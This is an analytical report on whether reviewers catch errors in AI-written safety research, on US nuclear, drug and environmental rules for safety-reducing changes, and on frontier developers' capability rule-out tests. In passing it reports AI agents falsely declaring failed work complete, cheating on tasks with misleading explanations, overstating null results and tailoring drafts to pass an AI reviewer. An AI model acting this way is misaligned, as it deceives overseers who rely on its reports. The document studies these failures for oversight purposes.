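Changing the type of document may achieve less than either side hopes. Anthropic's February document was a risk report, yet its section on automated research supported a "very low" rating with a survey that staff could easily read as an attempt to rule out a danger. Research on the card puzzle also suggests that instructions have limited effect. Dawson and colleagues report that telling people to try to disprove the rule generally brought only modest gains. In one study, about 35% of people succeeded when they were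 given this instruction and also had grounds for suspicion. About half of the students who personally wanted the rule to be false succeeded. The experiments differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the choice of writer matters more than the title of the document.

Ideally, Redwood would have outsiders with no financial conflict get the same access as employees and write the report, and the company would respond before publication. It doesn't think outsiders are obviously much better than employees at companies with relatively strong safety teams, though it expects the outsiders' independence to help.

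## Do reviewers catch the errors?

Independent reviewers with full access are useful only if they find the mistakes. Medical journals have tested ordinary peer reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers report.

### Errors planted in papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, 1998). The 221 who replied found two weaknesses on average, and according to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

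Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial at the *British Medical Journal*, using three papers that each contained nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, 418 to 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and the average reviewer found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. More than 60% noticed the easiest one, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, so the average detection rate for the other eight must have been 30% or less.

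The journal had also trained some of these reviewers. Soon after the training, they found more major errors than the untrained reviewers, but ASAPbio notes that this advantage had disappeared six months later. Training also made them more likely to recommend rejection, so it can apparently make reviewers stricter without making them lastingly better at finding errors. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes only that such training may slightly improve error detection.

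*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites another trial, in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. This is worrying for safety assessments, where drawing the right conclusion from the results is often the hardest step.

The trials probably understate what a determined reviewer can do, because someone who finds two serious faults may recommend rejection and stop looking. Peer reviewers also seldom have the data or the code, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out, so they can't check the most important parts of an analysis. Still, the trials are a fair guide to what a developer gets by sending a finished report to a busy expert. Missing an error isn't the same as missing a danger, but a 29% catch rate for major errors is far below the 60% that the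 reviewer in the earlier worked example needed.

### People checking AI-written work

People who check a machine's work are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should doubt it. In a systematic review, Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled trials of decision-support software for clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If clinicians without the software got 20% of cases wrong, clinicians given wrong advice on the same cases would get about 25% wrong.

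Something similar happened in an experiment with 758 business consultants, which Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe. Consultants with a language model did much better on tasks it could handle. On a task just beyond its ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it. That model is long out of date, but people who rarely see a model fail may have even less reason to check it.

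There is less evidence on how well people check AI-written research. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a problem from a published machine-learning paper, looks for a better method, runs the experiments and writes a new paper. It produced papers on 86 of 107 problems. Nine people scored 33 of these papers and rated them as highly overall as accepted human-written papers, while only AI reviewers assessed the other 53. Nobody had planted errors in the papers, so the scores don't measure how many mistakes these people would have caught.

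Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used much more demanding readers. They gave an agent the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' own authors to grade what it wrote. The agent was built on Claude Opus 4.8, which ScientistTwo also uses. After six days of work, its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect and presented this as a substantive finding. The same mistake in safety research would give false reassurance.

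The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. ScientistTwo's problems also came with ready-made ways of scoring a result, so its papers may have been better. But some of the difference could come from how closely the graders read the papers. They had worked on these questions for months, and such reviews take days, which is also why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

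Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into the same limit. They gave groups of agents a research field or topic, but no ideas, and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced enough for 45 papers and eight proposed programmes of experiments. One person would need more than seven months to check it all at three working days for each, which the researchers think is too short. They found no major scientific error in the part they had read. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

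### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers could take over some of this work, and they do find errors. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* reports that even GPT-4, now a very old model, found 7 of 13 errors planted in research papers, about as many as human reviewers found. More recently, an agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers, which few human reviewers would have had time to do, and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers.

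Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

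k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated, and as one vote if they always make the same errors. The measured average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel counts as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would not raise the total above about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Choosing models from different companies isn't a reliable fix, since in each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth four to six independent votes.

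These were short classification tasks, many of them ambiguous, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because the panel was again worth about two votes on a test with definite right answers. But the same number may not apply to newer models reading long safety reports. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite Kohli's result and ScientistTwo's 33 of 86 papers to argue that people can't read everything and that more AI reviewers of the same kind won't make up for it. They propose that experts check a random sample of what AI reviewers accept and publish the error rate.

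AI reviewers can also misjudge which problems matter. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, ran four AI review systems in six configurations on 48 papers about AI safety and alignment, half of them accepted by conferences and half rejected. Three configurations used Claude Opus, and on the rejected papers the best two of these raised 44% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. On the accepted papers, most systems marked 25–55% of their own concerns as decisive, meaning serious enough to justify rejection. The senior reviewers who made the final decisions had not treated any concern about those papers as decisive.

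One system would have rejected 97% of the accepted papers under Jin's main method of turning comments into verdicts, though Jin warns that such figures change a good deal with the method. Conference decisions are also an unreliable standard. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

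The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to send its own drafts for AI review, and in dozens of rounds the reviews never recommended acceptance. Their agreement with the experts' verdicts proves little, because a reviewer that rejects almost everything would also have agreed. The stronger evidence is that the AI reviews raised many of the specific problems that the experts later raised. Finding these problems did little good, because the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and keeping the same approach.

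AI reviewers can become too lenient when an author keeps revising to satisfy them. ScientistTwo revises its drafts in response to one AI reviewer, and Nam and colleagues also scored the results with a second reviewer that played no part in the revisions. On 49 problems, the first round of revision raised the acceptance rate from 47% to 80% with the reviewer that guided it, and from 49% to 73% with the outside reviewer. After a second round, the rate rose to 94% with the guiding reviewer but fell to 69% with the outside one. The first round seems to have improved the papers, while the second seems mainly to have tailored them to the guiding reviewer. A developer that lets agents redraft a safety assessment until an AI reviewer passes it runs the same risk.

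### A blind test for safety researchers

None of these studies measures how well safety researchers catch faults in AI-written safety research. A proposed blind test would measure this by giving researchers a set of AI-generated safety studies, some with serious faults known to the organisers, and counting how many of the faulty ones the researchers reject. The set should include sound studies, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Ideally, AI systems would have made the faults themselves, since people who plant errors tend to choose the kind that people make.

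Measuring the catch rate precisely would take a lot of time. With 40 faulty studies, a measured rate of 60% could be off by about 15 percentage points either way. If the organisers added 40 sound studies and allowed three days for each study, reading all 80 would take 240 working days, or about a year of one person's time. A much smaller test could still distinguish researchers who catch most faults from those who catch few.

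Nobody appears to have published results from such a test. Gusev and Bernal Neira's September 2026 survey of research on human and AI reviewers doesn't mention one. Until someone runs one, a developer that says experts have reviewed an AI-generated finding can't say how likely those experts were to notice a fault.

### What another hour of review buys

No trial described here varied how long reviewers spent on a paper, so the value of an extra hour is uncertain. The planted-error trials give a rough idea of what an extra reader adds. If each reader independently catches 29% of the major errors, a second raises the total to about 49%, a third to 64% and a fourth to 74%. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the gains are smaller. A second reading by the same person probably adds even less than a second reader would.

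A different kind of check can find errors that rereading never would. A reviewer can find a weak argument or an overstated conclusion in a write-up, but the write-up is a poor guide to whether the work was done. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study of scientific tasks in which AI agents ended 641 of 849 failed runs by reporting that the work was complete.

Rerunning the code catches invented or unrepeatable numbers, but it can confirm a result that is wrong for another reason. In an early version of ScientistTwo, without its later correction steps, rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores for all 50 papers in an audit. Yet one of those papers involved cheating on the task, and 11 described a method that didn't match their code. Comparing the text with the code exposed the mismatches. Similarly, if an agent tried many random starting points and reported the luckiest, rerunning its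 code from that point would reproduce the score. To catch this, a reviewer would have to use new starting points or look at the discarded attempts.

The raw transcripts and logs record those attempts, as well as what the agent chose not to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues could see from the logs that their agent had given up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model-use budget unspent. But transcripts are slow to read, and an agent's explanations can mislead a reader who skims them, as Fable 5.2's did when it cheated. Software can do some of the checking. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, automated checkers with access to the logs caught nearly all of the planted failures in running code, but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code.

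The program that checks results also needs to be checked. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents at first reported certified results for 269 of 289 mathematical problems. Another agent then examined the program that issued the certificates and found that it accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the results kept their certification, although none of the others turned out to be false. Rerunning the original program would have certified all 269 again.

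An extra hour of review is therefore usually more useful for a check nobody has done than for repeating one the finding has already passed. If reviewers have read the report and rerun the code, they could next read a sample of transcripts, or run the test on a model known to be dangerous and see whether the test flags it.

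## How do nuclear, drug and environmental rules treat changes that reduce safety?

Someone has to identify the findings that would relax a precaution before they can get extra review. US regulators have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Several of their rules let a company make a change without prior permission if it maintains or increases safety, but require permission first if it reduces safety. In most cases the company makes the first judgement about which kind of change it is.

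### Plans at a nuclear plant

US nuclear plant operators need emergency, security and quality assurance plans that satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations governs changes to these plans. Under paragraph (q), an operator may change its emergency plan without approval only if the plan still meets the NRC's standards and the operator has done and kept an analysis showing that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness. A change reduces effectiveness if it makes the operator less able to carry out an emergency function. The operator must get approval before making such a change.

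Suppose two people on each shift at a nuclear plant are responsible for estimating radiation doses in an accident. The plant's operator can add a third without approval. Cutting the number to one would normally need approval, unless the operator can show that new software lets one person do the job just as well. The operator's own analysis of the software then determines whether it needs approval.

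Paragraph (p) applies much the same test to security plans. The test in paragraph (a), on quality assurance, is instead whether a change reduces the commitments that the NRC accepted. Commitments are easier to check than effectiveness, because a reviewer can compare the old text with the new. But the operator may then need permission to drop a commitment that achieves nothing. The operator has the burden of proof at first, but if the NRC hasn't answered a request to reduce a commitment within 60 days, the reduction counts as accepted.

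### What counts as a minimal increase

Changes to the plant itself fall under *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The baseline is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the accidents that the operator has analysed. The operator may make a change without a licence amendment if the change does not alter the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria.

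Under four of the criteria, which cover known risks, the operator needs an amendment if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more cover accidents of a different type from any in the report and malfunctions with a different result. Of the remaining two, one applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel, and the other applies if the operator departs from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis.

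The word "minimal" dates from 1999. Before then, a change needed review if it might increase the probability of an accident at all, and operators applied the criteria inconsistently. Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, an increase in radiation dose is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the dose currently calculated for an accident and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 10 units and the limit is 25, the gap is 15, and the operator may add up to 1.5 units without asking the NRC.

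The operator measures the next change from the new figure, because the safety report is treated as including earlier changes. The gap is now 13.5 units, so the operator may add another 1.35. After seven such changes, the operator would have used up more than half of the original gap without NRC approval for any of them. The guidance limits this drift with a separate cap for each type of accident. Without a cap or a fixed starting point, a rule that allows small reductions in safety can let them add up to a large one.

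### When a new calculation makes a plant look safer

The criterion on calculation methods is the closest legal parallel to extra scrutiny for findings that would relax safety precautions, because it concerns evidence instead of equipment. An operator may adjust part of an approved method without new approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Engineers call a result conservative if it errs on the side of making the plant look less safe. An adjustment therefore needs approval only if it makes the plant look noticeably safer. If the operator switches to a different method, the NRC must already have approved that method for the purpose, whichever way the results move.

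The NRC intended this asymmetry. In its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency says that in 1999 it wanted to give operators "only a small degree of flexibility" when results became more reassuring. It had licensed the plants partly because of the safety margins in the old calculations, and an operator that recalculated those margins more favourably could use up some of them without changing the plant.

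NRC staff had also warned in 1997 against comparing results from different methods. Suppose the old method gives a dose of 10 units before a change to the plant and 12 after it. A newer, less cautious method gives 8 after the change. Comparing 10 with 8 suggests that the change made the plant safer, even though it made the plant less safe. The staff recommended using one valid method for both calculations. AI developers can make the same mistake when they change their tests between models, and they can avoid it by running both models on the new test.

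### San Onofre

The San Onofre plant in southern California shows what can go wrong when the operator classifies a change. Between 2009 and 2011 the operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the four steam generators for the plant's two working reactors. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. The tubes also keep the radioactive water from escaping.

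Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new generators to do the same job as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, made of a different alloy and held in place by different supports. Edison sought amendments for some related changes to the technical specifications, but concluded under section 50.59 that it didn't need one for the design itself.

On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the Unit 3 generators leaked after less than a year in service, and operators shut the reactor down. The leak released a small amount of radioactivity that posed no danger to the public. Steam had made neighbouring tubes vibrate and wear against each other, and eight of the 129 Unit 3 tubes that were pressure-tested failed. Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, also had unusual wear. NRC inspectors found that Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the speed of the flow around the tubes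 by a factor of three or four.

Among other grounds, section 50.59 requires a full review if a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction. For steam generator tubes, that likelihood depends partly on how much they vibrate, and Mitsubishi's model had wrongly predicted that vibration would not be a problem. The same faulty calculation therefore made the design look safe and a full review look unnecessary.

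Experts later disagreed about whether Edison had classified the change correctly. In 2012 a special NRC inspection team broadly accepted Edison's treatment of the main design changes but left open questions about calculation methods. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general found that agency inspectors had missed opportunities to notice weaknesses in Edison's evaluation, and that NRC officials disagreed about whether the company should have requested an amendment.

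An amendment might not have prevented the damage. To prevent it, NRC reviewers would have had to question the flow model, and they might have relied on the same results as Edison did. But a full review would have given people outside the project a reason to examine the change, and the public a chance to ask for a hearing.

The rule may also have influenced the design. According to Mitsubishi's report on the causes, its engineers considered changes that would have reduced the amount of steam around the tubes but decided against them, partly because the changes might have made it harder to justify the generators under section 50.59. Edison said it would never have installed equipment it believed to be unsafe. Still, a company that wants to avoid a long review has a reason to prefer a design that resembles the old one, even if a different design would be safer.

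Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at 70% power. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on the restart amounted to a licence amendment, which entitled opponents to a hearing. On 7 June 2013 Edison announced that it would shut both reactors permanently, citing uncertainty about when or whether it could restart. The commission later set the board's ruling aside because the plant had closed. Edison had saved time by avoiding an amendment at the start of the project, but the project ended with the loss of the plant.

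### Stronger warnings on drugs

A drug maker can usually tell whether it is strengthening or weakening a warning, so classifying a label change takes less judgement than classifying a change to a steam generator. Most substantial changes to a US drug label need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, but section 314.70(c)(6)(iii) of the drug regulations makes an exception for changes that increase safety. The maker can add or strengthen a warning based on newly acquired information as soon as the FDA receives its application. It can also strengthen dosing instructions to make the drug safer to use, or delete an unsupported claim that the drug works.

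A drug maker needs reasonable evidence that its drug causes a harm before it can add a warning, but it doesn't need proof. New analysis of old data counts as new information if it shows that a risk is more serious or more frequent than the FDA had been told. The warning takes effect while the FDA considers whether the evidence is sufficient, and the FDA can still reject it afterwards.

This permission has become almost a duty. In 2000 Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug got into an artery, and she lost her hand and then her forearm to gangrene. The label warned of this danger but didn't rule out the riskier injection method the clinic used. Levine presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million.

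Wyeth, the drug's maker, argued that federal law protected it because the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, so it couldn't blame the FDA for the weak warning. Federal law would have protected Wyeth only if there was clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger one.

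*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) clarified that defence. More than 500 people sued Merck, saying that its osteoporosis drug Fosamax had caused unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 to let it add a warning about fractures, and the FDA had rejected the wording. The Supreme Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. A company can't rely on the FDA's refusal if it gave the agency a weak or incomplete case for the warning.

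Makers who fear lawsuits may also warn about too much. Patients could then stop taking a useful drug, and doctors could overlook an important warning among many trivial ones. This is one reason for the FDA to demand evidence of harm and to keep the power to refuse new warnings. The duty also has a gap for generic drugs. Their makers generally have to copy the brand-name label, so the Supreme Court ruled in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients couldn't sue them under state law for failing to strengthen its warnings.

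Section 814.39(d) of the device regulations contains a similar exception for medical devices that need the FDA's most demanding form of approval. The exception also covers manufacturing, so a maker of heart valves can add a new quality test before the FDA approves the change, but can't remove a test that affects safety without that approval. Device makers have nearly the same freedom as drug makers to tighten precautions, but lawsuits give them less reason to do so, because in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims about the safety of such devices.

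### Emergencies, mistakes and better measurements

Rules for research on people make a much narrower exception. Under 45 CFR 46.108(a)(3)(iii), researchers must follow the plan their ethics board approved until the board approves a change, "except when necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject". If patients in a trial start fainting, the researchers can stop the drug immediately, but they need the board's approval to add a blood test, even if they think it would make the trial safer.

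An extra test in a drug trial can burden patients, and changing the procedure halfway through can spoil the results, which would leave people exposed to the trial's risks for nothing. When a change is likely to have mixed effects, it makes sense to review it whether it tightens or relaxes precautions, and to allow immediate action only in an emergency.

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. Section 402(o), known as the anti-backsliding rule, generally prevents the regulator from making certain limits less strict when it renews or changes the permit. Congress added the rule in 1987. It binds the regulator as well as the polluter, so a sympathetic official can't simply agree to a weaker limit.

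The exceptions matter because a permanent ban on loosening limits would keep even those set by mistake. A limit can be relaxed if the plant has changed substantially, if the regulator made a technical mistake in setting certain limits, or if events beyond the polluter's control make a weaker limit necessary. A polluter that installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still couldn't meet the limit, may also get a weaker one. Even then, the new limit can't be weaker than the national standards in force or cause the river to violate its own water quality standard.

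New information can also justify a weaker limit if it would have done so when the regulator issued the permit. But the statute excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods from this exception, so a factory can't get a weaker limit just because a newer test would have made the old limit look too strict. Like the NRC's rule on calculation methods, this makes it hard for a company to loosen a precaution by measuring the danger differently. The drawback is that some new measurements are better, and the rule can keep a limit in place after people have learned that it is stricter than necessary.

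### Approving a range of changes in advance

Requiring approval for each change works badly for software that its maker updates often. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a device maker describes future changes. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules.

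In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of a stroke in brain scans. The company's plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as the updated version still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed test and raises no more than a stated number of false alarms. If an update finds only 90%, the company should record the failure and keep the old version in use. If the company wants the software to detect brain tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

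As in a non-inferiority trial, the company sets the pass mark before it has any results. The FDA still depends on the company to run the test honestly, but it has at least agreed on what the test should be. Congress also limited, for devices, the kind of gradual drift that section 50.59 allows at nuclear plants. A maker seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one since changed under a plan.

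The NRC argues that section 50.59 can discourage operators from using better computer models, because they need a licence amendment even when the new model is more accurate. It proposes to let an operator change its calculation methods without seeking approval each time, if the NRC has first approved the operator's programme for checking them. The operator would have to verify that the software does what its designers intended, validate it against real data and estimate its uncertainty. The NRC cites FDA guidance on the credibility of computer models as a precedent.

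The NRC also proposes to let operators use numerical risk estimates, such as the expected frequency of reactor core damage, to show that a change would make an accident or malfunction no more than minimally more likely. The estimate would have to come from a model that covers the change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The operator would also have to preserve its safety margins and layers of backup protection. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the full package, which covers much more than section 50.59, could save the agency and the industry as much as $1.86 billion. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the package would also give operators more flexibility to change their emergency plans.

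The argument about better models is a good one, because a strict rule on reassuring results can't distinguish a careless calculation from a more accurate one without an expensive review. At San Onofre, a serious validation programme might have exposed the faulty flow model, but a weak one would have let the operator rely on the model with even less outside review. The result depends on how demanding the NRC is when it approves a programme and how closely it inspects the work afterwards.

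Recent changes to the NRC's oversight of large reactors also cut resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by half, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Fewer inspections aren't necessarily worse, but an agency that gives operators more freedom to classify their own changes has more reason to check those decisions later. As of September 2026, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 26 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

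### What this would require for AI

All these rules start from a named baseline, such as a safety report, an approved label, a research plan or an old permit. Most then test whether a change would reduce safety. Companies must also keep records that inspectors can check. Under section 50.59, a nuclear plant's operator must write down why each change didn't need a licence amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. According to the eCFR, it must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. Inspectors can therefore review changes made without NRC approval, including any that were wrongly classified as not needing it.

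AI developers keep some of these records but have no agreed baseline. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer puts the same filter on a new model whose answers to the remaining 1% are twice as harmful. This isn't a relaxation under the test for emergency plans, because the filter still does its job as well as before, but the risk has doubled under the test for changes to a plant, which covers both the likelihood and the consequences of an accident. A developer that hasn't chosen a test in advance can pick the one that avoids a review.

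It is also harder to tell whether a change reduces safety when it affects an AI safeguard than when it affects a drug label. When Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's filters to catch fewer harmless requests, an observer could have called this a loosening because the filters blocked less, and Anthropic could have answered that they were no worse at blocking dangerous requests. But a finding that a change doesn't reduce safety also supports relaxing a precaution, so it needs evidence like any other such finding. If the developer's own classification decides whether a change gets close review, a mistake in that classification can keep the finding from reaching the reviewers.

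A plan approved in advance could work for a filter of this kind. The developer would name a fixed set of attacks, state how many the filter must stop, and update the filter freely as long as each version passed. Attackers change their methods, so the developer would need to add new attacks regularly and should still test each version against the old ones. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a new general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything the model might be able to do.

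No outside authority has the NRC's or FDA's role in frontier AI. Laws have begun to impose duties on frontier developers, but a developer that wants to loosen an ordinary filter generally decides for itself whether it may. It also writes the policy that the change must satisfy and can revise it. Outside evaluators such as METR can criticise a decision but can't block it. Putting the burden of proof on the developer has less effect when the developer also judges whether it has met that burden.

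Developers could copy the record-keeping without waiting for a regulator. Whenever they decide that a change to a safeguard does not loosen it, they could record the baseline, the evidence and the name of the person who made the decision, preferably someone outside the team that wants the change. An outside reviewer could then examine a random sample of these records. This would be most useful where a developer decides that a more capable model needs no new precautions.

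## What must AI developers show before treating a model as lacking a dangerous capability?

Developers usually decide that a more capable model needs no new precautions on the grounds that it can't do anything dangerous enough to require them. They could once show this with fairly simple tests. Models now pass many of those tests, so each developer has had to decide how to treat a model that might be dangerous.

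### How a rule-out test works

A developer first sets a capability threshold, such as the one for known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Because it would be unsafe to ask beginners to build a weapon with the model's help, developers run a rule-out evaluation on a proxy, an easier task that the dangerous one requires, such as answering questions about laboratory methods. A model that fails the proxy task is presumably below the threshold, though passing doesn't necessarily mean it is above.

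The proxy also becomes worse at distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones as models improve, because more harmless models pass it even though the test is no easier. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model is above the threshold, and that 95% of models above it and 90% of models below it would now pass. A pass leaves the chance at about 2%, and a failure lowers it only to about 1%.

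Developers can also set the pass mark well below the threshold to get a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic thought these lapses posed little risk at the time.

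### From a failed test to an argument

A model's failure at proxy tasks is only part of the case that it is harmless. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could write the rest as an inability argument, a safety case that depends on what the model can't do. In its example, which covers cyberattacks, the main claim is that the model has no capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into claims about particular risk models, which describe how someone could use the AI to cause harm. It then derives proxy tasks from each risk model, specifies the setting in which the AI will attempt them, and attaches the results as evidence.

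In one invented risk model, a criminal with no hacking skills uses an AI to shut down a water company. The criminal would have to find a weakness in the company's network, write code to exploit it and reach the control system without setting off an alarm. A proxy task for the second step might be to exploit a known weakness in a practice network. The developer would then have to defend four claims: that its list of risk models includes every serious one, that an AI able to help with the real attack could also do the proxy task, that the testers got the best performance the AI was capable of, and that the AI failed the task.

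The last claim is the easiest to check and the only one the test score directly supports. If the developer is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, the whole argument has about an 81% chance of being sound. If the argument is unsound, the model may still be safe, but the test provides no reassurance. If the chance of danger was 2% before the test, and a sound argument would remove all doubt, the 19% chance that the argument is unsound still leaves a nearly 0.4% chance of danger. That is almost four times the strictest threshold in the earlier worked example.

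A criminal needs every step of an attack to work, so the developer may only have to show that one step is beyond both the criminal and the model. A skilled hacker might be able to do that step, so the same test result could justify giving the model to beginners but not to experts. The developer therefore has to say which users its argument covers. A reviewer can more easily notice that the argument doesn't cover experts if the developer writes out each claim separately instead of giving only a score.

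### When Anthropic could no longer rule it out

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its policy required ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model, once a model passed certain thresholds, including one for weapons. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had reached the weapons threshold, because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. If the company had needed to show that the model had reached the threshold before activating ASL-3, the same test results would have let it release Opus 4 under the weaker protections.

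When it published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards on its own without placing an unreasonable burden on its operations. It doubted it could do the same for higher levels, some of which might need help from governments. A rule to activate a precaution whenever a danger can't be ruled out will be much harder for a company to follow if the next precaution could halt its business.

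Anthropic handled uncertainty about automated research differently. Its policy at the time set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests meant to rule out this capability. For both models, Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, relying mainly on its staff's judgement and the survey of 16 employees that METR later criticised.

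For weapons, Anthropic treated an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, but for automated research, it used judgement to conclude that the model had not. It made that judgement matter less by committing, when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6 despite finding that the model was below the threshold. A developer can adopt a precaution before settling whether its policy requires it, if the precaution takes little enough effort.

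### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks after that report, Anthropic replaced the policy. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A large trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

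Uncertainty about whether a model had a dangerous capability was enough for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own models, but it was a weak basis for asking rivals and governments to act. This was one reason Anthropic revised its policy. It also did so because governments were acting slowly and because one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. The new version also weakened some of Anthropic's commitments.

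The policy now asks frontier developers to make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause catastrophic harm in particular ways, instead of setting fixed levels for the most capable models. Anthropic says it expects to meet this standard for weapons and misalignment but can't guarantee it. The burden of proof is still on the developer, but the standard of proof is vaguer because Anthropic can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

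For now, Anthropic's own leaders decide, as they did for Opus 4.6. In April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, gained the power to request an external review of a risk report and the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Neither power lets the trust or the reviewers reject an argument and keep a precaution in place.

The threshold for automated research has changed as well. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates to at least twice its earlier rate for reasons that probably include automation. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of methods each used to triple in a year, the combined gain was ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

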